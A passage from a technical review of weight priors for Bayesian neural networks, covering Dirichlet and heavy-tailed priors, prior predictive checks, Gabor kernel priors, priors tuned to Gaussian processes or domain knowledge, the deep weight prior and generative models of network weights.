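where $\tau$ is a scale for the whole layer, $\lambda_j$ sets the unit's budget, and the random shares $\xi_{jk}$ divide it among the unit's incoming weights. More variance for one weight leaves less for the others. The experiments used networks with 16 hidden units, small enough for a high-quality MCMC sampler. They compared the Gaussian with the horseshoe, an established heavy-tailed prior without the shares, and with two versions of the new prior:

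| Test (lower is better) | Gaussian | Horseshoe | Dirichlet horseshoe | Dirichlet Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, 100 examples, error | 2.601 | 2.079 | 2.359 | 1.887 |
| Simulated data, 500 examples, error | 1.150 | 1.113 | 1.106 | 1.107 |
| Abalone age, 10% of data, error | 2.918 | 2.578 | 2.475 | 2.702 |
| Abalone age, all data, error | 1.990 | 1.949 | 1.965 | 1.956 |
| Breast cancer, NLL | 0.1288 | 0.1005 | 0.0943 | 0.1004 |
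| Breast cancer, ECE | 0.0267 | 0.0320 | 0.0305 | 0.0291 |

The gains over the Gaussian are large with little data and nearly disappear with more, much as in the one-weight example. On the breast cancer dataset, the three heavy-tailed priors each had an accuracy of 96.5%, against 93.9% for the Gaussian, but with 114 test cases the difference is three patients. The Gaussian had the best calibration on this dataset.

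In the same work, the researchers also separated the effect of the dependence from that of the heavy tails. They replaced the linked shares with independent ones that had the same individual distributions, so weights no longer competed for a fixed budget. The two versions predicted almost equally well, but the linked version used fewer effective parameters, and as many or more of its weights could be set to zero before its predictions suffered. In these small networks, competition between weights made the network sparser but did little for its accuracy.

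## Checking a prior by the functions it produces

A prior can match a real feature of trained weights and still make predictions worse, as the heavy-tailed priors did in convolutional networks. A more direct check is to draw weights from the prior, run the untrained network with them and look at its predictions. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check.

A linear chain illustrates Wilson and Izmailov's point that a weight prior has no meaning without an architecture. In a chain of $L$ layers with one unit each and no nonlinearity, the output is the input times the product of $L$ weights. If every weight is $N(0,1)$, the slope has variance 1 at any depth. But its typical size (the geometric mean of its absolute value) is about $e^{-0.635L}$, which is 0.28 for two layers and 0.006 for eight. The deep chain almost always gives a nearly flat line and occasionally a very steep one, even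 though the prior on each weight is the same as in the shallow chain.

*All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar effect in fully connected networks with standard Gaussian weights. As the depth increases from two layers to four and then eight, the sampled functions flatten towards horizontal lines.

### Sampling predictions before training

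To run the check, one draws a complete set of weights from the prior, holds them fixed and passes a set of inputs through the network. The outputs are the values of one sampled function at those inputs. Repeating this a few hundred times shows the range of functions that are likely under the prior. The check requires no labels or approximate posterior.

Averaging the draws gives the prior predictive distribution,

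$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

but the average can hide a problem. Tran and colleagues drew weights for LeNet5, a small convolutional network, and recorded the class probabilities over the MNIST training images. Averaged over 200 draws, the ten digits came out about equally likely. Yet each of the three individual draws they display put most of its probability on a single digit for the whole dataset. So the prior expects a network that gives nearly every image the same label, and is merely unsure which label it will be.

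### The Gabor prior

Pearce and colleagues built a structured prior for the first layer of a convolutional network and judged it almost entirely in this way. First-layer kernels of trained image networks resemble Gabor functions, striped patterns that fade with distance and that also approximate early processing in animal vision. The weight at column $x$ and row $y$ of a kernel is

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

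with rotated coordinates $x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ and $y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$. The angle $\theta$ turns the stripes, $\lambda$ sets their spacing and $\psi$ shifts them. The other two parameters control how the pattern fades. For a kernel of width $f$, each draw uses

$$\theta\sim U(0,\pi),\quad \sigma\sim U(2,10),\quad \lambda\sim U(1,f),\quad \psi\sim U(-\pi,\pi),\quad \gamma\sim U(0,1.5)$$

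where $U(a,b)$ is the uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$. For example, $\theta=\psi=\gamma=0$, $\lambda=4$ and $\sigma=10$ give a 5×5 kernel in which every row is about $(0,-0.98,0,0.92,0)$. It compares the brightness of the second and fourth columns, so it responds to vertical edges.

This prior is implicit, meaning that it is easy to sample from but has no readily computable density. Five random numbers determine all 25 weights of a greyscale kernel, so the draws lie in a subset of at most five dimensions within the 25-dimensional space of kernels. Taken literally, the prior rules out all other kernels, so no amount of data could produce one that is not a perfect Gabor function. Adding independent Gaussian noise to each weight removes this restriction, but the noise made the trained networks worse in an ablation on MNIST.

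Pearce and colleagues also structured the final layer, which turns hidden features into class scores. Their attempts to do this independently of the earlier layers had little success, presumably because nobody can say which class a feature should support before knowing what it detects. So they drew the earlier weights first and made the final layer depend on them:

$$p(w)=p(w_{\text{earlier}})\;p(w_{\text{final}}\mid w_{\text{earlier}})$$

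The recipe passes 10 or 20 training images of each class through the randomly drawn earlier layers and records how strongly each feature responds. If a feature responds more to trousers than to shirts, its weight for the "trousers" class tends to be large and positive, and its weight for "shirts" smaller or negative. The prior therefore depends on a few labels, so a Bayesian analysis that used the same images again would count them twice.

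### Four tests of the Gabor prior

The tests used networks with one to three layers and 16 first-layer kernels of size 5×5. Pearce and colleagues rescaled the Gabor draws to the same overall mean and variance as the independent Gaussian weights, so a difference in scale cannot explain the results. The first three tests used untrained networks and only the Gabor part of the prior:

| Test | CIFAR-10, one layer: independent | CIFAR-10, one layer: Gabor | Fashion-MNIST, three layers: independent | Fashion-MNIST, three layers: Gabor |
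|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of predicted classes | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| Correlation, same class | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Correlation, different classes | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Class-agnostic accuracy | 0.523 | 0.528 | 0.562 | 0.581 |

**Entropy** measures how evenly a random network spreads its predicted labels over the classes, averaged over 500 networks. If the logarithms are natural, 0.75 corresponds to an even spread over about 2.1 classes and 1.05 to about 2.9. The Gabor prior had higher entropy on all three datasets at every depth, so it reduces the one-label problem. But high entropy alone is weak evidence that a prior is good, because a network that chose among ten labels uniformly at random would get the highest possible score, 2.30.

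**Correlation** measures how closely one of the network's outputs for one image tracks the same output for another image across 50 draws of the weights from the prior. A useful prior should give higher correlations within a class than between classes, so that learning the label of one shirt affects predictions for other shirts more than for trousers. On CIFAR-10 with one layer, the Gabor prior lowered both correlations by 0.19 and left the gap between them at 0.01. On Fashion-MNIST with three layers, it raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.18. Over the nine combinations of dataset and depth, the gap was larger with the Gabor prior in five, smaller in two and the same in two.

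**Class-agnostic accuracy** measures how well an untrained network separates pairs of classes, such as cars and birds, with 1,000 images of each. The network splits the images into two groups, and the score is its accuracy or the accuracy with the two labels swapped, whichever is higher. Because the higher value is used, random guessing would average about 0.509. The Gabor prior scored highest in all nine comparisons, but the CIFAR-10 scores are barely above chance, and the one-layer difference is only 0.005, with standard errors of about 0.002 on each score.

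Training curves compare ordinary training from different starting weights, averaged over ten runs. Together, the Gabor and final-layer priors usually made the network learn faster, in addition to the small gain in accuracy mentioned earlier. Ablations with one layer on MNIST showed that each prior helped, with most of the benefit coming from the Gabor kernels.

Pearce and colleagues never computed a posterior, partly because the Gabor prior has no convenient density and partly because errors in approximate inference could have masked the prior's effect. Their results therefore show that Gabor kernels are a better starting point for training than independent Gaussian weights, but not that a Bayesian network with this prior predicts better. Ordinary training can also move the weights away from their starting values without penalty, whereas a prior continues to influence the posterior.

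### Tuning a prior to match a Gaussian process

If a prior fails such a check, one can adjust it until its sampled functions resemble those from a chosen target. Tran and colleagues use a Gaussian process as the target, whose covariance function directly controls how large and how smooth the functions are.

They compare the two distributions of functions by their outputs $f$ at a random set of measurement points. With $\psi$ now standing for the adjustable parameters of the weight prior, the objective is

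$$\min_{\psi}\ \max_{c}\ \Big(\mathbb E_{f\sim\mathrm{GP}}[c(f)]-\mathbb E_{f\sim\mathrm{network}(\psi)}[c(f)]\Big)$$

The critic $c$ is a second network, trained to score the two sets of functions as differently as possible, but its score cannot change faster than its input. The largest possible difference between the two average scores is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At a single point where the Gaussian process has standard deviation 1 and the network's output is Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation 2, the distance is 0.80. Shrinking the weight variances until the output's standard deviation is also 1 brings the distance to zero. The algorithm trains the critic for 200 steps, adjusts $\psi$ once and repeats.

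Estimating the Wasserstein distance requires only samples from the two priors. Earlier work used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also requires the entropy of the network's functions, and that entropy has no usable formula. In the comparison by Tran and colleagues, methods based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence improved the match for a few iterations and then made it worse.

The simplest version tunes one weight variance and one bias variance per layer. The result is still a factorised Gaussian, with no links between the weights. A hierarchical version draws each layer's variance at random and tunes the distribution it comes from. Both went into stochastic-gradient MCMC on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, with these accuracies in per cent:

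| Network | Standard Gaussian | Standard Gaussian, cooled | Tuned Gaussian | Standard hierarchical | Tuned hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 74.65 | 74.08 | 75.15 | 75.22 | 76.51 |
| PreResNet20 | 85.34 | 87.70 | 86.86 | 87.26 | 88.20 |
| VGG16 | 81.47 | 82.25 | 83.34 | 86.03 | 87.03 |

Tuning the prior improved both accuracy and NLL every time. But in the two deeper networks, letting the variances be random helped more than matching the Gaussian process. In PreResNet20, cooling the posterior under the standard Gaussian prior worked better than tuning the Gaussian prior.

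Tran and colleagues also tried choosing the variances that make the training data most probable, using a Laplace approximation to estimate that probability. On UCI regression and CIFAR-10, the resulting Gaussian priors did consistently worse than those matched to a Gaussian process. For a network with one hidden layer, they also used cross-validation to compare 6,561 combinations of variances. Some did slightly better than their own, but the search took nearly three months of processor time. Matching a Gaussian process therefore looks like a way to find good variances with little computation, though not necessarily the best ones.

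Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, put the Gaussian process into the weight prior directly. Mercer's theorem breaks its covariance function into a series of fixed patterns $e_n$, each with a variance $\lambda_n$. If $a_n(w)$ is the amount of pattern $n$ in the function that the network computes with weights $w$, the prior is

$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac12\sum_n\frac{a_n(w)^2}{\lambda_n}\right)$$

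For Brownian motion, a jagged random path, the patterns are sine waves with $\lambda_n=1/\big(\pi^2(n-\tfrac12)^2\big)$. An amplitude of 0.1 lowers the log density by 0.01 in the first wave and by 4.5 in the tenth. The density depends only on the function the weights produce together, so this prior makes the weights depend on each other, unlike the tuned Gaussian above. A form of stochastic-gradient MCMC can sample from this prior by estimating the sum from a few random patterns and input points at each step.

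In Alberts and Bilionis's test on Brownian motion, networks sampled using 20 patterns were visibly too smooth, even though those patterns cover 99% of the variance. About 1,000 patterns were needed before a statistical test could no longer distinguish the networks' values from real Brownian motion, except at time points near zero. Extra layers made the match worse. Alberts and Bilionis have no proof that the match becomes exact in the limit. One reason for caution is that the formula gives the same density to every weight setting that produces a given function, so functions with many such settings get extra probability.

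They also forecast atmospheric carbon dioxide up to two years ahead from four years of data. Their prior included the upward trend and the yearly cycle, and its forecasts continued the cycle. The comparison network with independent Gaussian weights had a different architecture and no information about the trend or cycle, so the example mostly shows that the prior can encode such knowledge.

### What a Gaussian process leaves out

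One objection to this approach is that people use neural networks to do things that standard Gaussian processes cannot. The covariance function of a Gaussian process fixes in advance which inputs count as similar, whereas a network can learn that from data. Wilson and Izmailov's warning against making networks imitate simpler models applies here.

The smooth covariance function that Tran and colleagues use can be a poor fit for images because it depends only on the pixel-by-pixel distance between two inputs. A black image with one white pixel of value 1 has a squared distance of 1 from a completely black image, but a squared distance of 2 from a copy with the white pixel moved one place to the right. The Gaussian process therefore treats the dot as more similar to an empty image than to the same dot one pixel over. A convolutional network with pooling does nearly the opposite, which is right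 for most image tasks.

How much this matters depends on how closely the prior can match its target. When tuning adjusts only a few variances per layer, a convolutional network keeps its architecture and its posterior can still learn features. That probably explains why tuning helped on CIFAR-10 even though the target Gaussian process is a poor measure of similarity between images. A more flexible prior could match the Gaussian process more closely and lose more by doing so. Tran and colleagues call their choice of target "essentially heuristic" and accept that priors tailored to the data or architecture may be preferable in some applications. Priors learned from trained kernels are one example.

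### Targets taken from the problem

A modeller who knows something specific about the task can use that as the target instead. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, write the knowledge as a penalty $\phi(w,x)\ge0$, which is zero when the network with weights $w$ respects it at input $x$. They then treat zero penalty on $k$ unlabelled inputs as if they had observed it:

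$$p(w\mid\phi)\propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\phi(w,x_i)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

A small $\tau$ enforces the rule strictly. Variational inference approximates the resulting distribution with a Gaussian whose covariance is $\sum_j v_jv_j^\top+\sigma^2I$. The few learned vectors $v_j$ correlate the weights, which makes this a structured prior, and standard samplers can use its density.

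One penalty discourages a digit classifier from reacting to background pixels. Another encodes a clinical rule about which intensive-care patients need treatment for low blood pressure, and a third penalizes predictions that a pendulum with friction gains energy. Networks drawn from the new prior followed these rules far better than networks drawn from an isotropic Gaussian. The average penalty fell from 0.26 to 0.02 for the digits, from 0.29 to 0.0006 for the clinical rule and from 134 to zero for the pendulum.

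Those numbers are less impressive than they look, because trivial networks can satisfy all three rules. A classifier that always gives the same answer ignores the background, one that always recommends treatment never breaks the clinical rule, and a pendulum that the network always predicts to be hanging at rest never gains energy. The results after training are a better test:

| Task | Isotropic Gaussian | Matched to a Gaussian process | Domain knowledge |
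|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with misleading patches, accuracy (%) | 76.41 | 75.49 | 78.21 |
| Intensive care, AUROC | 0.6981 | 0.6979 | 0.6983 |
| Pendulum, error (lower is better) | 0.0036 | – | 0.0041 |
| Pendulum, energy penalty (lower is better) | 0.0319 | – | 0.0025 |

Domain knowledge clearly helped on the digits task, where the patches correlate with different labels in training and testing and the rule adds information missing from the training labels. It made almost no difference on the intensive-care task. The pendulum predictions were much more consistent with the physics but no more accurate, which Sam and colleagues attribute to the 18,000 labelled examples already being enough. The prior matched to a Gaussian process, built with Tran and colleagues' method, did no better than the isotropic prior.

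Sometimes an expert knows only how predictable the outcome is. A single gene may explain about 1% of the variation in a trait such as height, and a prior that favors large effects will then tend to fit noise. In *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*, Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2021) tune the prior until the share of variance explained by functions drawn from it matches the expert's belief. They combine this with a prior on how many inputs matter, and report better accuracy than existing priors on public datasets and in a genetics application.

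### Calibration before any data

Calibration is another possible target. *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) argues that independent Gaussian weights can make a network miscalibrated before it has seen any data. The paper applies these networks to scientific simulators. Given an observation, the network returns a probability distribution over the simulator settings that might have produced it. If the network is calibrated, its 90% regions contain the true setting 90% of the time.

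Suppose the setting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An untrained network would be calibrated if it returned this uniform distribution for every observation. But nothing ensures that predictions averaged over random weights are uniform. If the average puts 90% of its probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that interval contains the true setting only 40% of the time. On one benchmark, Delaunoy and colleagues tried Gaussian priors with a range of standard deviations, and none was calibrated. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a small amount of data to fix this. That is plausible but unproven, and some combination of architecture and variance could happen to be calibrated before training.

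The argument does not carry over directly to ordinary classification. With ten equally common classes and independent final-layer weights, the prior is symmetric across classes, so its average prediction is 10% for each, which is perfectly calibrated. The prior behind the MNIST draws that favoured a single digit was of this kind, so it would have passed a check of average calibration.

For simulators, Delaunoy and colleagues tune the mean and standard deviation of every weight so that the network's functions match a Gaussian process centred on the known distribution of simulator settings. The weights stay independent, but the average prediction becomes almost perfectly calibrated before training. After mean-field variational inference at $T=1$, the networks avoided overconfidence with as few as about ten simulations, although they needed more simulations than ordinary networks to give precise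 answers. At $T=0.01$ they learned faster but were sometimes overconfident. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) argues that caution is preferable because overconfidence can lead scientists to reject a correct theory, while excess caution only delays rejecting a wrong one.

An ordinary Gaussian prior came close to the tuned one when its standard deviation was well chosen. When it was poorly chosen, the network was badly calibrated on small budgets or failed to learn. Here too, much of the benefit seems to come from choosing a sensible scale for the weights, which is also possible with a factorised prior.

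## Learning a kernel prior from trained networks

The Gabor prior covers only the first layer, and nobody has a comparable formula for the deeper ones. But trained networks contain thousands of kernels. A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training examples, so it can learn the pattern in these kernels without a formula. Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2019) built a prior over kernels this way in *The Deep Weight Prior*.

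### From source networks to a prior

Convolutional networks trained on similar datasets tend to end up with similar kernels. Atanov and colleagues turn this into a stronger assumption. For a given architecture and kind of data, they suppose that the trained kernels of each layer all come from one distribution, whatever the dataset. Kernels from networks trained on notMNIST, a set of greyscale letters, would then be samples from the distribution that also produces MNIST kernels. CIFAR-100 would play the same role for CIFAR-10. The procedure has five steps:

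1. Train several source networks from different random starting points, with L2 regularisation. Without the penalty, weights that hardly affect the loss can keep much of their random starting values, which leaves the kernels noisy. Atanov and colleagues found regularisation crucial for getting clean, structured kernels.
2. Collect the kernels layer by layer, since kernels in different layers differ in size and purpose. The second layer of a notMNIST source network has 256 input and 512 output channels, so it supplies 131,072 kernels. The first layer supplies only 256, which is one reason to train more than one network.
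3. Discard kernels with a small norm. They have almost no influence on predictions, but they make the generative model harder to fit.
4. Fit a variational autoencoder (VAE) to the remaining kernels of each layer.
5. Freeze the half of the VAE that generates kernels, and use it as the prior for that layer of the target network. If it kept learning, the analysis would count the target images twice, the same danger as in the expectation-maximisation recipe.

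A VAE consists of two small networks. The encoder takes a kernel $w$ and returns a Gaussian distribution over a short code $z$. The decoder takes a code and returns a mean and a variance for every weight of the kernel. The two are trained together to reconstruct kernels accurately from their codes, with a penalty on code distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. Atanov and colleagues used a two-number code for each 7×7 kernel and a four-number code for each 5×5 kernel. To generate a new kernel, one draws a code from the standard Gaussian, decodes it, and adds noise to the decoder's means using its variances.

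If the source networks contain many kernels near zero, a prior fitted after discarding them gives such kernels too little probability. This may make it harder to switch off unneeded channels in a target network.

The prior also copies the scale of the source kernels, which may not suit the target network. In the MNIST experiment, each second-layer output channel sums the responses of 256 kernels in the source network but 32 in the target network. If those responses are roughly independent, kernels of the same scale produce outputs about 2.8 times smaller in the target network. The CIFAR source networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output, so the overall scale of their kernels had almost no effect on the function they computed. The target network did not use batch normalisation, so its function did depend on kernel scale.

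### A density with an integral in it

Under the deep weight prior, the density of a kernel is

$$p(w)=\int p(w\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz,\qquad p(z)=N(0,I),\quad p(w\mid z)=N\big(\mu(z),\ \mathrm{diag}\,\sigma^2(z)\big)$$

where $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma^2(z)$ are the outputs of the decoder. For any fixed code, the weights of the kernel are independent. They become dependent because they share the code. Suppose a code is a single number, and the decoder gives two weights the same mean $z$ and a variance of 0.1 each. Each weight then has a total variance of 1.1 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.91. A neural network as the decoder can go well beyond correlation. Some codes can produce edges and others blobs, with little probability in between.

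In the two-weight example the integral has a simple answer, but with a neural decoder it doesn't. The deep weight prior is therefore implicit, like the Gabor prior. That is awkward for variational inference, which needs the divergence of the approximate posterior $q$ from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=-H(q)-\mathbb E_q[\log p(w)]$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is easy to compute when $q$ is Gaussian. Averaging $p(w\mid z)$ over randomly drawn codes $z$ gives an unbiased estimate of $p(w)$, but the logarithm of that average is a biased estimate of $\log p(w)$.

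For example, suppose $p(w\mid z)$ is 0.01 for half of all codes and 1.99 for the other half. The true density is 1, so its logarithm is 0. A single random code gives either −4.61 or 0.69, with an average of −1.96. Averaging the density over two codes before taking the logarithm raises the expected estimate to −0.98. The estimate is always too low in expectation, so the estimated divergence is too high. More codes would shrink the error, but a given kernel usually has appreciable density under only a small fraction of codes, so random draws mostly miss them.

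### The reverse model and the auxiliary bound

Atanov and colleagues get around this with a reverse model $r(z\mid w)$, a network that takes a kernel and returns a distribution over the codes likely to have produced it. It has the same form as the VAE's encoder. By Bayes' rule, $p(w)=p(w\mid z)\,p(z)/p(z\mid w)$ for every code. Take logarithms, add and subtract $\log r(z\mid w)$, and average over codes drawn from $r$:

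$$\log p(w)=\mathbb E_r\!\left[\log\frac{p(w\mid z)\,p(z)}{r(z\mid w)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(r(z\mid w)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid w)\big)$$

The divergence on the right is never negative, so the expectation is a lower bound on $\log p(w)$. It contains only densities that one can compute. It is also the quantity that a VAE maximises while learning to model the kernels in the first place. Putting it into the usual objective $\mathcal L$ gives, for a single kernel,

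$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid w)]+H(q)+\mathbb E_q\,\mathbb E_r\big[\log p(w\mid z)+\log p(z)-\log r(z\mid w)\big]\ \le\ \mathcal L$$

For a whole network, the bound has one entropy term and one code term for every kernel. The gap $\mathcal L-\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$ is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(r(z\mid w)\Vert p(z\mid w))$ over kernels drawn from $q$. The bound is tight only if the reverse model $r(z\mid w)$ matches the true distribution of codes $p(z\mid w)$ for the kernels that $q$ produces.

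Each training step takes a batch of target images and samples every kernel from $q$ as $w=m+s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, so that the sample is differentiable in the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The reverse model then samples a code $z$ for each kernel in the same way. The training objective is the log-likelihood of the batch, scaled up to the full dataset, plus $\log p(w\mid z)+\log p(z)-\log r(z\mid w)-\log q(w)$ for each kernel. Its gradient updates $q$ and the reverse model, while the decoder stays fixed. The objective no longer contains the logarithm of an average, so this gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$. The reverse model has to keep learning because its inputs are now noisy draws from $q$ instead of trained source kernels.

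In the experiments, $q$ was mean-field and covered only the convolutional layers. The weights of the fully connected layers, which hold 57% of all parameters in the CIFAR-10 network, were point estimates.

Sampling could avoid the bound. Although $p(w)$ has no closed form, the joint density $p(w\mid z)\,p(z)$ does, so a stochastic-gradient sampler could draw the weights and codes together and then discard the codes. This would add four unknowns to the 25 weights of a 5×5 kernel. Atanov and colleagues instead suggest newer forms of variational inference designed for implicit distributions.

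### How loose the bound is

To estimate the gap, Atanov and colleagues compared their bound with a tighter one that averages over 10,000 codes per kernel before taking the logarithm, which is far too slow for training but fine as a check. Their bound was about −23,400 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) and the tighter one about −10,000, so the gap is at least 13,400. Drawing codes at random from $p(z)$, with no reverse model, gave −128,300, so learning the reverse model removed nearly nine tenths of the difference from the tighter bound. If the remaining 13,400 nats were spread evenly over the 4,128 kernels of the MNIST network, the bound would still understate the density of a typical kernel by a factor of about 26. Atanov and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate and treat it as a sanity check.

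The gap causes harm only when it varies between kernels, because training then behaves as if the log prior were $\log p(w)$ minus the gap at $w$. A gap that is the same for every kernel, however large, shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best $q$ unchanged.

A poor reverse model can pull the fitted posterior too hard towards zero and make it overconfident, as an example with one weight shows. Let the code be $z\sim N(0,1)$ and let the weight $w$ equal the code plus noise of variance 1, so that the prior on the weight is $N(0,2)$. The true distribution of codes for a given weight is $N(w/2,\,1/2)$, but suppose the reverse model returns $N(0,1)$ for every weight. The gap between the log prior and its lower bound is then $0.15+w^2/4$, and subtracting it from the log prior leaves a bound with the shape of $N(0,1)$. With one observation $y$ of noise variance 1, the posterior should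 have mean $0.67y$ and variance 0.67, but the bound gives a mean of $0.5y$ and a variance of 0.5.

A trained reverse model should do much better than this. But nobody knows how the gap varies from kernel to kernel for the deep weight prior, so its experiments measure the combined effect of the prior and this distortion.

### Priors with an explicit density

A prior with a computable density would not need an auxiliary bound. Atanov and colleagues considered several such priors, but note that the flexible ones usually take a lot of memory or computation.

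Kernel density estimation (where "kernel" has an unrelated meaning) puts a narrow Gaussian on every collected kernel and averages the Gaussians, so it has to keep the whole collection. With 131,072 stored kernels for the second layer and 4,096 kernels in the same layer of the target network, evaluating the prior once takes 537 million comparisons.

A normalising flow passes Gaussian noise $u$ through an invertible function $f$, and the density of $w=f(u)$ follows from the change-of-variables formula:

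$$p(w)=p_u\big(f^{-1}(w)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(w)}{\partial w}\right|$$

Because $f$ is invertible, the noise must have as many dimensions as the kernel, so a 7×7 kernel needs 49 numbers where the VAE used two. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, kept the flow small by modelling one weight at a time. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and fitted an 11-parameter flow for each layer to the weights of agents trained on other tasks. With this flow as the prior in MCMC at $T=1$, agents earned higher rewards on a held-out set of games than with Gaussian or Laplace priors. The flow treats the weights in a layer as independent, so it can learn heavy tails but no pattern across a kernel.

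The simplest explicit prior is a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the collected kernels. It is an automated version of the correlated prior that Fortuin and colleagues wrote by hand. For a 5×5 kernel it has 350 parameters, and its divergence from a Gaussian $q$ has an exact formula. On MNIST, however, it did slightly worse than the deep weight prior and even than independent standard Gaussian weights.

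Atanov and colleagues suggest that the fitted Gaussian did worse than the standard Gaussian because training may have found a poor local optimum, and because a Gaussian cannot represent several clusters of kernels. Suppose half of all trained weights lie near 1 and half near −1, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted Gaussian then peaks at zero, where there are almost no weights, and its density at 1 is about eight times too low. Clusters can't be the full explanation, because the standard Gaussian also has a single peak. The fitted Gaussian's scale, copied from the source networks, may have contributed, although the deep weight prior copies it too.

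Another option is to keep the autoencoder and change the space of codes. Beketov and Snopov (2026), in *Reparameterization through coverings and topological weight priors*, build on earlier findings that small patches of natural photographs, and the kernels that networks learn from them, lie near a surface described by two angles. One angle rotates the pattern, and the other changes it from an edge into a bar. Rotating the pattern by 180° and reversing the sign of the other angle gives the same kernel, so the surface closes into a Klein bottle. Flat two-number codes cannot cover such a surface without a tear. They built a VAE with codes on a Klein bottle and propose it as a kernel prior. So far it has learned only artificial pictures of circles, and an ordinary VAE reconstructed those more accurately. They had difficulty learning the kernels themselves with the shallow autoencoders they tried.

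### Independence between kernels

The main limit of the deep weight prior is that it describes kernels one at a time. For layers $l$, input channels $i$ and output channels $j$, the prior on the whole set of kernels is

$$p(W)=\prod_{l}\prod_{i,j}p_l(w_{lij})$$

In the first layer of a network for colour photographs, each output channel has three kernels, for red, green and blue. Detecting an edge in brightness requires roughly the same pattern in all three. If the prior drew each kernel independently from ten equally likely patterns, all three would match only once in a hundred times. A typical draw might pair a vertical edge in red with a blob in green. With enough data, the network can still learn matching kernels, but the prior does not help it do so.

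The prior also leaves out dependence between layers. A second-layer kernel that works well on a map of vertical edges may be useless on a map of colour patches, but the prior gives it the same probability whichever channel it will receive. A network drawn from the prior therefore has realistic kernels in an arbitrary arrangement. *Bayesian Generative Models for Knowledge Transfer in MRI Semantic Segmentation Problems* (2019), which applies the deep weight prior to medical scans, likewise learns a distribution over the kernels of each layer.

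Atanov and colleagues acknowledge that modelling the dependence between layers might yield a distribution over trained networks instead of trained kernels, but say it could take far more data and computation. It could need more data because one source network supplies 131,072 examples of a second-layer kernel but only one example of a network.

### Generative models of whole networks

Researchers have since trained generative models on large collections of complete networks. The arbitrary order of hidden units is a major obstacle, because a layer of 100 units can be reordered in about $9\times10^{157}$ ways without changing the function the network computes. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, prove that if the random initialisation and the training procedure treat the units of a layer alike, training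 produces each order with the same probability. A generator must learn all the equivalent orders, be trained on networks whose units have been matched to a common order, or have the symmetry built in.

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, examined four early generators and found that they mostly reproduced or blended their training networks. For one generator, 94% of the outputs lay within a distance of 10 of some training network, while the training networks were all more than 50 apart. Three of the four offered no better trade-off between accuracy and novelty than adding random noise to a trained network. The fourth did, but it behaved much like averaging its training networks.

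Memorisation would be a serious fault in a prior. If the prior consists of $N$ stored networks, the posterior can only change how much each one contributes to an average, and it cannot include a network outside the collection, however much target data is available.

More recent generators use flow matching. During training, a model receives a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and the point $w_t=(1-t)w_0+tw_1$ between random noise $w_0$ and the weights $w_1$ of a trained network, and learns to predict the direction $w_1-w_0$. To generate a network, the generator starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

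Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, accounts for two symmetries. The first is that reordering a network's units doesn't change its function, which Erdogan handles by matching every network to a common reference. The second occurs in the many networks that use the activation function $\max(0,x)$, where doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. Erdogan removes this freedom by scaling each unit's incoming weights to norm 1, which places them on a sphere, and one version of the flow moves along that sphere. For a breast cancer classifier with 802 parameters, the generated networks were as accurate as trained ones. For an MNIST network with 7,960 parameters, they reached 71% to 79% accuracy, against 93% for trained networks, though averaging the predictions of several generated networks made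 up most of the difference.

*DeepWeightFlow*, by Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), also matches units before training and handles networks of about 100 million parameters. At that size, it compresses the weights with principal component analysis, which keeps only the main directions in which the training networks differ. Its standard training set has 100 networks, which can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions. Used as a prior, it would give zero probability to any weights outside that tiny subspace.

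Piven and colleagues build the symmetry over unit order into the flow itself, so no matching is necessary. They trained it on 10,000 independently trained MNIST networks and checked both the accuracy of the generated networks and how closely their weights resembled the nearest training network:

| MNIST networks | Accuracy (%) | Similarity to nearest training network |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained | 95.9 | 0.557 |
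| Trained, plus random noise | 92.2 | 0.971 |
| DeepWeightFlow, units matched | 72.9 | 0.595 |
| Flow with built-in symmetry | 94.4 | 0.553 |

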